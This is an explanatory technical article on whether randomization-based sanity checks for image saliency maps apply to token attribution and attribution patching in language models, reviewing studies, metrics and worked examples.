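# Do the sanity checks for image saliency maps apply to language-model attribution and circuit tracing?

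## What the tests on image saliency maps showed

A saliency map shows which pixels of an image contributed most to a neural network's output. It is one form of attribution, which scores how much an input, or a component inside the network, contributed to a chosen output. Researchers have made saliency maps for image classifiers since the early 2010s, often to check whether a classifier relied on the object in a photograph or on something irrelevant behind it. In 2018 a group at Google Brain reported that some popular kinds of map barely changed when the group replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers. Researchers now use related methods on language models to score the words of a prompt or the components inside the model. Some also trace circuits, which are subsets of components that together produce a given behaviour.

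The 2018 sanity checks apply to any method that researchers use to explain what a trained model has learned, including language-model attribution and circuit tracing, because such an explanation has to change when someone erases what the model learned. The failures found in image models carry over only to language-model methods that contain the step that caused them, and researchers have to test each method for this.

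### Four ways to compute a map

An image classifier takes an image $x$, which is a long list of pixel values, and computes one score for each class. Here $S(x)$ stands for the score of the class in question before the network converts it to a probability, a number that researchers call a logit. The plainest map is the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

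A large value at a pixel means that a small change there would change the score a lot. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer and is also used in training, computes the whole map in one backward pass. Gradient maps tend to look noisy, and much of the later work aimed to reduce the noise.

Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the value of its pixel:

$$E_{\text{grad}\times\text{input}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

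The rationale comes from linear models. If $S(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient is just $w$, and the product $w_i x_i$ is exactly what pixel $i$ added to the score. Integrated gradients (IG) extends the idea to networks that are not linear. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $\bar{x}$, a reference input that stands for "absent" and is often a black image, to the real input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

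$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla S(x_t)\, dt, \qquad x_t = (1 - t)\,\bar{x} + t\,x$$

Here $x_t$ is the image a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the real input, and $\nabla S(x_t)$ is the gradient map at that image. The pixel scores add up to $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$, the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and the baseline.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Most of these networks send each neuron's value through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The true gradient passes back through a ReLU only where the forward value was positive. Guided backpropagation adds a condition and also deletes the backward signal wherever that signal is negative:

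$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Here $f^l$ is the forward value and $R^{l+1}$ is the signal from the layer above. The result is no longer the gradient of the score, but it looks far better, with crisp outlines of the object instead of noise.

Another method, Grad-CAM, uses the last convolutional layer, which outputs a coarse grid of detected features. It weights each feature by its average gradient, adds the weighted features and keeps the positive part, which gives a blurry patch over the relevant region. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that patch by the guided backpropagation map to restore fine detail.

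### Random weights and random labels

In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compared saliency maps from trained and randomly initialized networks and found them similar, both visually and numerically. The same year, they expanded this workshop paper into a NIPS conference paper built around two tests.

The parameter randomization test compares a trained model's saliency map with that of a model with the same architecture but partly or wholly random weights. In the cascading version, the researchers re-initialize the layer nearest the output, recompute the map, then re-initialize the next layer down as well, and continue until every layer is random. In the layer-by-layer version, they re-initialize only one layer and keep the trained weights in all the others. They ran the tests on Inception v3, a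 large classifier of ImageNet photographs, which they randomized in 17 steps, and on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). They measured how similar two maps were by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the values, and by two measures of visual similarity, including SSIM, which compares images patch by patch.

The data randomization test shuffles the training labels instead of randomizing the weights, so a picture of a seven might be labeled "two". The researchers trained a network on the shuffled labels until it reached more than 95% accuracy on the training set. It could do that only by memorizing the labels, and it did no better than chance on new images. If a saliency map shows why an image belongs to its class, this network's map should differ from that of a network trained on the true labels.

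Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the weights in the upper layers were randomized. For a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, Adebayo and colleagues found that the guided backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from the map for a network with entirely random weights. They compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which uses no model or training data but also produces a plausible picture of what matters in an image.

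*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) corrects part of this result. It reports a bug in the 2018 code that kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when the randomization reached the early layers. The X-ray comparison randomizes those layers too, so the bug may have affected it. The verdict still holds, because in the 2019 paper's own runs, randomizing the last layer left the guided backpropagation map unchanged, and a map that does not depend on the last layer cannot explain which class the network chose.

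### The split verdict on integrated gradients

The IG and gradient × input maps of the trained and random networks remained similar when the researchers took absolute values, but the rank correlation between the two networks' maps fell to zero when the researchers kept the signs.

*A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply by two of IG's inventors to the workshop paper, explains the similarity. About 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. With a black baseline, the factor $(x - \bar{x})$ is zero at every black pixel, so IG gives those pixels a score of zero whatever the weights are. Two lists of non-negative numbers that share many zeros have a high rank correlation for that reason alone. In a simulation with random vectors, shared zeros in half the positions were enough to push the correlation above 0.8. The near-perfect correlation in the workshop paper was therefore mostly due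 to the black pixels.

When they left the black pixels out, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, but it levelled off at about 0.4. To see why, they multiplied the image separately by two random vectors and compared the absolute values of the two products. The average correlation was 0.424, so the image alone, without any network, accounts for the remaining 0.4. Once they also restored the signs, no correlation remained.

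Sundararajan and Taly examined one method on MNIST and argued only that the workshop paper had not shown IG to be untrustworthy, which is a weaker claim than that IG is trustworthy. The longer paper by Adebayo and colleagues responded by reporting both versions of the correlation. Both sides can be right, because the test result depends on both the method and how its output is displayed. IG passes as a list of signed numbers, but many people have viewed it as a heat map of absolute values, which mostly reproduces the input image.

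For a linear model $S(x) = w \cdot x$ with random weights, the gradient map is $w$, which is pure noise. Gradient × input is $x \odot w$, which is zero wherever the image is zero and tends to be large wherever the image is bright, so it looks like a grainy copy of the image. Multiplying by the input makes the scores sum to the model's output, but it also copies the input's structure into the map.

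### How altered backward rules lose the model

Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the input, so its failure needs another explanation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) derived one in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They analyzed a small network with random weights, made up of a layer of many convolutional filters, each applied to one small patch of the image at a time, followed by a ReLU and a layer that computes the class scores.

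At each patch, the backward pass adds up the filters that responded to the patch, each weighted by its connection to the class score. A filter responds when its dot product with the patch is positive, so the filters that responded lean, on average, in the direction of the patch itself. In the true gradient the connection weights are positive as often as negative, the contributions cancel, and noise remains. Guided backpropagation deletes the negative ones. Now every weight in the sum is positive, the average survives, and the patches add up to the picture:

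$$s_k^{\text{GBP}}(x) \approx x \quad \text{for every class } k$$

The formula no longer depends on the class. Training still has some effect on the map, because trained filters ignore flat regions and respond to edges. Guided backpropagation therefore shows outlines on a trained network, whereas on a random network it reproduces the whole photograph. But this filtering is nearly the same for every class. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, and randomized only the dense layers above them, the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. They also made an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda so that the network labelled it "busby". This changed the gradient map a great deal but left the guided backpropagation map almost the same.

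The local filters mattered as much as the altered rule. In a random network without convolutions, where every hidden unit receives the whole image, guided backpropagation produced noise, as the other methods did. Even with 70,000 hidden units in such a network, it recovered a shrunken test image less well than it did in a convolutional network with 64 filters. Language models do not share this convolutional architecture, so analogies with them require care.

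Sixt and colleagues found a different cause of the same failure in a family of methods that includes most versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). These methods start from the class score and pass "relevance" back towards the pixels using their own rules. One common rule divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons below it in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Applying this rule to one layer amounts to multiplying by a matrix with no negative entries, so the whole backward pass is a long product of such matrices.

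Under mild conditions, products of this kind converge to a rank-one matrix, $C = c\gamma^{T}$. Multiplying this matrix by any vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^{T}v)$, which is always a multiple of $c$. Here $v$ carries everything the later layers contribute, including the choice of class. Once the product has converged, these contributions can change only the overall scale or sign of the map, and normalizing the map for display removes the scale.

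Sixt and colleagues measured the effect by feeding two unrelated random vectors into the backward pass at a late layer and comparing the results at the early layers. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the altered rules produced results with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, one version of LRP gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

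DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input, was the only altered rule that did not converge. It lets positive and negative relevance mix as they move back through the network, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the rest. The simplest LRP rule, which keeps the signs, also did not converge. In a ReLU network of this type, it is mathematically identical to gradient × input.

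*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these accounts describe the known oddities without predicting new ones. It proposes reading the maps as showing what input information the network uses, rather than as a score for each pixel. The maps would then have a use, though a more limited one than their inventors intended.

### What the test can and cannot decide

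A map that stays the same under randomization might still be the right map. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) made this point with MNIST, where the digit is the only thing in the image. A correct map for the trained network highlights the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, because the image contains nothing else, and then a good method gives similar maps for both networks. In the paper's causal terms, the task confounds the comparison because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researchers test it on.

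They therefore built tasks in which the trained and random networks should use different parts of the image. In one task, each image held a digit and either a rectangle or a circle, and one network learned to name the digit and another the shape. In another, each image was a pair of ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one picture determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. Its maps, like the plain gradient maps, highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from the maps of a random network.

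This is good evidence that the 2018 verdict on guided backpropagation was too sweeping, but it does not show that the method is reliable. Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, and they compared trained networks with fully random ones rather than randomizing layers progressively from the top down. A network that learns to ignore baboons may well do so in its convolutional filters, which, according to Nie and colleagues' analysis, are the part of the network that guided backpropagation does reflect. The map could therefore pass the redesigned test without reflecting the layers above.

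The stronger criticism is of using the randomization test to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared its ranking with that of a different kind of evaluation, in which they blurred the regions of a photograph that a map scored highest and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did substantially better on this measure than the gradient, gradient × input and IG, which is nearly the reverse of the order under randomization.

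Their first explanation is that the test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a map is random static, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity, which counts as a perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave a good deal like static, so some of their success may have little to do with the model.

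Binder and colleagues also argue that randomizing layers from the top down changes the network less than it seems to. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to a patch of lawn, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map must leave the lawn blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Binder and colleagues proved a bound on how often a group of weak activations outweighs a group of strong ones. For groups of equal size and a tenfold gap in strength, the bound is about 3%.

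Skip connections also affect the test, since they carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Randomizing one late convolution in ResNet-34 left the scores for the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with their old values, because most of the signal bypassed that convolution. The explanation barely changed, which was correct given how much of the network's behavior remained. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have skip connections around every attention and MLP block, so anyone who randomizes a single layer of a language model should check how much the output changed before judging the explanation.

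Several members of Binder's team had developed LRP, one of the methods that do badly under randomization, and the measure they prefer has weaknesses too. As they acknowledge, blurring produces images unlike those the network trained on. ImageNet photographs also tend to show one object in the middle, so a map that only traced the object would probably score well. But the team's argument about noise does not depend on that measure, and it seems decisive against using the randomization test to rank methods. The test can still be used to check whether an explanation responds at all when the model's behaviour changes.

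Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explanation of a trained model. A map of fresh random numbers would pass every time and explain nothing. Failing the test is informative only if the randomization changed what the model computes on the inputs in question and a correct explanation would have changed too.

Randomization tests also don't detect two other known failures of saliency maps. Methods such as IG give different scores for the same prediction when the baseline changes, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), treats the choice of baseline as one of the assumptions that researchers must report. Adversaries can also make a map show almost anything while barely changing the prediction.

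## Random weights and word-level attribution in text models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The gradient of the model's output with respect to one token's embedding is a vector of the same length. To measure how much each token mattered, researchers have to reduce that vector to a single number.

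### From a vector to one score per token

Most studies use one of two reductions. If $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $g_i = \partial S / \partial x_i$ is the gradient of the output $S$ with respect to it, the two scores are

$$a_i^{\text{norm}} = \lVert g_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k g_{ik}^2} \qquad\qquad a_i^{\text{signed}} = x_i \cdot g_i = \sum_k x_{ik}\, g_{ik}$$

The L2 norm is the length of the gradient vector. It measures how fast the output would change if the embedding moved in the most effective direction, and it is never negative. The signed sum adds up gradient × input over the dimensions of the embedding. It is positive for a token that raises the output and negative for one that lowers it.

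Researchers reduce IG vectors to token scores in the same two ways. With the signed sum, the scores still add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and for the baseline. The norm loses this property and also discards the sign, much as absolute values do in an image map. For images, whether IG passed the randomization test depended on whether researchers took absolute values.

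### Two studies with opposite results

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the parameter randomization test on BERT, an encoder that reads a whole text at once. They fine-tuned it to classify film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative, and explained its output with IG and the signed sum. Then they randomized its weights in cascade, from the classifier at the top down through the encoder layers, with ten random draws at each step.

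They compared the new token scores with the original ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point the same way, 0 for unrelated lists and −1 for opposite ones. The median was close to zero from the first step on, when only the classifier was random, and the median rank correlation was also close to zero. IG without the multiplication by $(x - \bar{x})$ behaved the same way. A model trained on shuffled labels gave visibly different explanations. The evidence is thin, though, because the team showed results for one sentence, "it is such a fantastic movie", and repeated the measurements on just ten samples.

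Kokhlikyan and colleagues concluded that the findings for images do not directly transfer to text. An embedding's dimensions have no visible pattern that the factor $(x - \bar{x})$ could copy into the explanation, and the positive and negative contributions largely cancel when summed.

Their own image results weaken the contrast. For the image classifier Inception, they relied on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, which was about twice as high with the multiplication as without it. But Inception's rank correlations fell to about zero as soon as the last layer was random, with or without the multiplication. Rank correlation was the only similarity measure they applied to both kinds of model, and by that measure the image and text results agreed.

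Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) got a much less reassuring result in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They took four pretrained encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and added a classification head that averaged the encoder's outputs over all tokens and passed the average through two dense layers. They trained these classifiers on four datasets: financial headlines, SST-2, the longer IMDB film reviews, and short biographies labelled with one of 28 professions. They updated at most the last two encoder layers during training.

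For each classifier, they made an "untrained" counterpart by re-initializing the head and leaving the encoder unchanged. They also trained each classifier a second time from a different random head. The two trained versions agreed on 88 to 98% of their predictions, so one might expect their explanations to agree too, and much more closely than those of a trained and an untrained model.

The researchers reduced gradients with the L2 norm, took the top 25% of tokens from each model and measured the overlap, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. They tested the plain gradient, IG and two other methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. KernelSHAP deletes many different subsets of tokens and fits scores to the changes in the output. These are the average overlaps, in percent, over the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset:

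| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| IG | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

Chance alone produces some overlap. Two random choices of a quarter of $L$ tokens share $L/16$ tokens on average, and together they contain $L/4 + L/4 - L/16 = 7L/16$, so the expected overlap is roughly

$$\frac{L/16}{7L/16} = \frac{1}{7} \approx 14\%$$

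All three gradient methods are far above chance. An overlap of 69% means about four in five of the top tokens were the same for the trained and the untrained model. KernelSHAP's 29% is much closer to chance, and it would be lower without RoBERTa on IMDB, which had an overlap of 85%. The other 15 cases average 25%.

Top-ranked tokens can also differ widely between two trained models. For one sentence about a "deftly wrought suspense yarn", two trained versions of a classifier both predicted a positive review, but their top tokens had only "at" and "yarn" in common. One version's top tokens included "substance" and "coloring", while the other's included "heart" and "suspense". If equally good models differ this much, a low overlap between a trained and an untrained model is weak evidence that a method reflects what the model learned in training.

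### Why the results differ

The number of randomized layers cannot explain the disagreement. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found dissimilar scores after randomizing only the classifier, and Zafar and colleagues randomized a head with two dense layers, which is if anything a larger change.

The reduction to one score per token is a better candidate. Suppose that the head is a single vector $v$, and that the output is the dot product of $v$ with the encoder's summary of the text. The gradient for token $i$ is then $g_i = J_i^{T} v$, where $J_i$, the token's Jacobian, is the matrix that describes how the summary changes when the token's embedding changes. Take two tokens with two-dimensional embeddings. Token A has the Jacobian $4I$ and the embedding $(1, 1)$, and token B has the Jacobian $I$ and the embedding $(2, -1)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Now replace the trained head $(1, 0)$ with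 a random one of the same length, $(-0.6, 0.8)$:

| | Head (1, 0) | Head (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, token A | (4, 0) | (−2.4, 3.2) |
| Gradient, token B | (1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Norm, token A | 4 | 4 |
| Norm, token B | 1 | 1 |
| Signed sum, token A | 4 | 0.8 |
| Signed sum, token B | 2 | −2 |

The norms are identical before and after, so the top token stays the same. The signed scores go from 4 and 2 to 0.8 and −2, and the cosine similarity between the two pairs is −0.08. The same change of weights therefore gives a perfect match when tokens are scored by the norm and no match when they are scored by the signed sum. In this example, the norm measures only how strongly a token moves the encoder's summary, while the signed sum also depends on whether that movement raises or lowers the class score through the head. Jacobians in real encoders are not multiples of the identity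 matrix, so real norms would shift somewhat when the head changes.

The KernelSHAP result fits this account. KernelSHAP gives each token one signed number directly, without a norm, and it is the only method in the comparison by Zafar and colleagues whose overlap fell sharply. But it also differs from the other three methods in using deletions instead of gradients, so the fit is only suggestive.

The similarity measure also matters, and it is a problem in the more reassuring study. The last layer of a BERT classifier is linear, so reversing the signs of all its weights reverses the sign of every token's score. Random initialization is equally likely to produce any set of weights and the same weights with opposite signs. As long as the researchers keep explaining the same class, every positive cosine is therefore as likely as the corresponding negative one, and the median will tend towards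 zero whatever the scores are. This would happen even if randomization left the size of every token's score unchanged and only flipped all the signs together in half of the draws.

The spread of the rank correlations would be more informative than their median. Kokhlikyan and colleagues report a wider spread for text than for images, but this does not show that any of the original ranking survived randomizing the weights. Their example sentence has only about seven tokens, and correlations between unrelated rankings of seven items have a standard deviation of about 0.4.

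Cosine similarity would have been misleading in the opposite direction if anyone had applied it to norms. Two lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have an expected cosine of about 0.75 because all the numbers are positive. Measuring the overlap of top tokens avoids this problem but ignores the sign of the attributions.

The "untrained" models may also have retained information from training. SST-2 has two classes of nearly equal size, so a model with no information about sentiment would be right about half the time. The four models with random heads had accuracies of 21, 22, 30 and 80%. Swapping the labels predicted by the 21% model would raise its accuracy to 79%. Most of these models apparently still separated good reviews from bad ones but attached the wrong labels, because the encoder below the head had retained information about sentiment.

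In that case, correct explanations might well single out the same words for both models, so the large overlap would not show that the gradient is independent of the model. Yona and Greenfeld made a similar objection to the image tests. The researchers also compared explanations only where the two models predicted the same class. Given the models' accuracies, this was at most about a third of the sentences for BERT on SST-2.

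This explanation of the disagreement is an inference from the published numbers. Confirming it would require randomizing a single set of models in cascade into the encoder and applying both reductions and both similarity measures at every step. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used the signed sum throughout, while Zafar and colleagues used the norm for all their randomization results and left randomizing the encoder to future work. Differences between the models may also contribute, since Binder and colleagues cite findings that the same method can perform very differently under randomization when the model and task change.

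### Deletion tests on trained and untrained models

Researchers usually evaluate token attribution with a deletion test, in which they remove the tokens with the highest scores and measure how much the output changes. Zafar and colleagues used a version that replaces tokens one at a time with the model's unknown-word symbol, starting with the highest score. They recorded the percentage of tokens they had to replace before the prediction changed. A low percentage counts as a good result.

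On the trained models, every method did better than random scores. For BERT on SST-2, random scores needed 61% of the tokens, the gradient 50%, IG 38% and KernelSHAP 22%. But most methods also beat random scores on the models with untrained heads. For BERT on SST-2 with an untrained head, random scores needed 49%, the gradient 42%, IG 43% and KernelSHAP 26%. A few did not, including the gradient methods for BERT on the financial headlines. For RoBERTa on IMDB, every method needed nearly 100%, probably because that untrained model always predicted the same class.

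Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure of the attribution methods, which seems too harsh. Some tokens still affect the output of a model with a random head more than others, and a good attribution method should find them. But the result does undermine a common use of deletion tests. If a method beats random scores on a model that has not learned the task, beating them on the trained model does not show that the explanation reflects what the model learned. Zafar and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the same score on untrained models before relying on it.

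The norm, which hides a change of classification head, also did better than the signed sum on the deletion test. When Zafar and colleagues replaced the norm with a signed sum, the results got worse in all but two cases. With IG on BERT and IMDB, the share of tokens that had to be deleted rose from 39% to 74%, compared with 58% for random scores. A likely reason is that removing tokens with a large effect on the encoder's summary tends to disturb the prediction, whatever the direction of that effect. A researcher who chose a reduction by the deletion test alone would pick the norm, and the resulting scores may barely respond to the layers that choose the class.

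### Decoder-only models

BERT and its relatives are encoders with a few output classes. Most current language models are decoder-only, which means they read from left to right and assign a logit to every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. Studies of token attribution in decoder-only models mostly compare methods with deletion tests, and the ranking of the gradient methods depends a good deal on which version of the test is used.

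In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, by removing tokens, which they did by setting the tokens' embeddings to zero. They first removed the top-ranked tokens and measured how much probability the correct next token had left, then kept only the top-ranked tokens and measured how much it regained. The total in this table is the area under the curve for the second test minus the area for the first, so higher is better. Known 1000 contains factual sentences to complete, SQuAD contains questions about a passage, and IMDb contains film reviews.

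| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| IG | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The plain gradient did worse than random scores on two of the three datasets, and gradient × input was close to random on two. IG did much better. The paper's own method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), did best on all three. LTP starts from the vector that the model uses to compute the target token's logit and sends it through the network in one backward pass, with the activations held fixed. Each token's score is the dot product of its embedding and the vector that reaches its position, so it can be positive or negative.

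LTP is an altered backward rule, like the ones that failed on image classifiers, but it keeps the negative contributions that those rules ignored. The main LTP experiments do not include a randomization test. However, LTP's scores for 1,024 attention heads had a correlation of 0.80 with those from activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another prompt and measures the effect on the output. The two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. This is better evidence that LTP tracks the model than the deletion results are, but it concerns internal components on one artificial task and does not show that the token scores are right.

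IG does not perform well in every study. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which presents another gradient-based method for language models, compares example attributions and concludes that IG "performs poorly for LLMs". It argues that the path from a zero embedding to the real one passes through points unlike anything the model was trained on.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in a popular pair of deletion metrics, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Soft-NS keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and measures how close the output stays to the original. Soft-NC removes tokens with that probability and measures how far the output moves. A method that gives every token a high score will keep more text under Soft-NS and so get a better result. On IMDb with Llama, random scores kept 80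 tokens on average while IG kept 18, and random scores did better, 0.132 to 0.089.

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average of $s_i^{\alpha}$ over the text equals a fixed value $\pi$. All methods then keep the same expected number of tokens. With this correction, the gradient methods beat random scores on the Soft-NS measure for both Llama and Mistral, another open model. On the Soft-NC measure, they beat random scores on only one model. On the other, IG and random scores both averaged 0.499, and the plain gradient averaged 0.490. Most of the advantage over random scores appeared when the test kept or removed more than half the text, so the gradient scores seem poor at picking out the few tokens that matter most.

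The same paper introduces Grad-ELLM, which had the best average score on the corrected Soft-NC measure for both models. At each layer, it multiplies what attention carries over from a token by the gradient of the next-token logit, sums over the channels and sets negative totals to zero. Unlike guided backpropagation, it computes the true gradient and sets negative totals to zero only afterwards, so the theory of why guided backpropagation fails does not apply to it directly.

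The uncorrected measures cast doubt on some of the largest reported gains. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, score a token as

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta\, H_i + \gamma\, K_i)$$

Here $M_i$ follows attention from the token to the position of the prediction, weighted by the size of what it carries. $H_i$ measures the curvature of the output around the token's embedding, which a plain gradient misses, and $K_i$ measures how much masking the token changes the output distribution. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were both 0.5. On a test of long-range word associations with Llama-3.1-70B, HETA had a Soft-NC of 9.9, compared with 1.55 for the next best method and 0.13 for IG.

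Soft-NC does not control how much text each method removes, so part of that gap may come from how the scores are distributed. Pramanik and colleagues also tested whether attribution fell on the passage that contained an answer or on an irrelevant story placed before it. IG scored negative on every model, meaning that the story received more attribution. This measure is defined on scores that add up to one, so it cannot exceed 1, yet HETA's reported values reach 5.10, which makes the size of the differences hard to judge.

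Some recent work does without gradients. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compute

$$A_i = \log \frac{\Pr(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{\Pr(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with token } i \text{ unknown})}$$

They compute the denominator by averaging over every token that could stand in position $i$, weighted by the model's probability for each token there. The score is negative when this average gives the response a higher probability than the actual token does. They applied the score to seven prompts and eight models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. Since the score depends only on the model's probabilities, it changes whenever randomization changes those probabilities enough to alter the ratio.

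None of the main experiments in these four studies compares an explanation of the trained model with one of a randomized model. The usual control is random scores or random tokens. *XU-RS* (2026), a September preprint on explaining a model's uncertainty between answers, likewise compares the effect of masking the top-ranked token with the average effect of masking 20 randomly chosen ones. Searches of recent preprints found no parameter randomization test of token attribution on a current decoder-only model.

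The nearest recent evidence comes from *Playing the network backward* (2026), which applies cascading randomization to ViT-B/16, an image-classification transformer. When the whole network was random, maps from one of the paper's own attribution methods still had a rank correlation of 0.454 in absolute value with the originals. A transformer's lack of convolutions therefore does not guarantee that randomizing its weights will change a map. It is unclear how far this applies to text, because token embeddings, unlike image patches, do not carry visible structure into the network.

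For some methods, the result of one step of the test can be worked out from the formula. Attention weights depend only on layers below the output matrix, which turns the model's final state into logits. If researchers randomized that matrix alone, mean attention would give every token the same score as before, even though the model would now predict different words. Yet mean attention beat IG on all three datasets in the deletion tests by Jantsch and colleagues, so a method can score well on deletion while being completely insensitive to the part of the model that selects the next word. HETA's factor $M_i$ would also stay the same, and only the curvature and masking terms could change. Gradient × input, IG with the signed sum and LTP all start from the output matrix, so their scores would generally change, but only an experiment can show by how much in a trained model.

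## Attribution patching compared with the interventions it estimates

Researchers who score components inside a language model can check their scores against an agreed measurement, activation patching, in which they change a component's activation and observe the effect on the output. Researchers who score the words of a prompt have no agreed measurement to check against. Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of all those runs at once, and its formula is almost the same as gradient × input.

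### Patching one activation at a time

Nanda introduced the gradient method in the post *Attribution Patching*, and uses two prompts for GPT-2 Small, an early open model from OpenAI, to explain activation patching there. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). The metric is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

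The researcher runs the clean prompt and stores every activation. Then they run the corrupted prompt, overwrite one activation with its stored clean value, and let the later layers compute as usual. Suppose the logit difference is −3 on the corrupted prompt and rises to −1 when the researcher patches one attention head, a unit that moves information between token positions. The effect of that head is then +2.

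Nanda applied this to the residual stream, the vector at each token that every layer adds its output to. In the early layers, only patches at the second mention of a name restored the clean answer. From about layers 7 and 8 onward, only patches at the last token did. The model therefore moves the information about the repeated name from its second mention to the last token at around layers 7 and 8.

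Researchers also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one, which measures a different effect. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Inserting one head's clean value into the corrupted run restores the answer, but corrupting one head in the clean run leaves the answer unchanged, because the other is still enough. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one makes the answer wrong, and restoring only one does not restore it.

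Each patch requires a forward pass. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each of them at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Patching single neurons takes far more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens in *AtP*.

### From the patch to the gradient

Let $M(a)$ be the metric as a function of one activation $a$, with the prompt and the model's weights fixed, and let $a'$ be the value of the same activation on the other prompt. Activation patching measures $\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$. A first-order Taylor expansion around $a$ replaces the curve $M$ with its tangent:

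$$\Delta \approx \hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Attribution patching estimates every patch with two forward passes and one backward pass, because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the model. Nanda estimated that this reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000 in the GPT-2 XL example.

Gradient × input with a baseline is $(x - \bar{x}) \odot \partial S / \partial x$. Attribution patching is the same product with the activation $a$ as the input and $a'$ as the baseline, summed over the activation's dimensions and with the opposite sign. The sign changes because gradient × input estimates what the present value adds relative to the baseline, while attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing that value with the baseline. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) call the method input × gradient in *Matryoshka Attribution*.

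An activation that is the same on both prompts gets a score of zero whatever the weights are, as a black pixel does under a black baseline. In a decoder-only model, this covers every position before the first token that differs between the prompts. The zeros are correct, since replacing a value with itself has no effect. But comparisons of a trained and a randomized model should leave those positions out, because the shared zeros would raise the rank correlation, as shared zeros did for MNIST.

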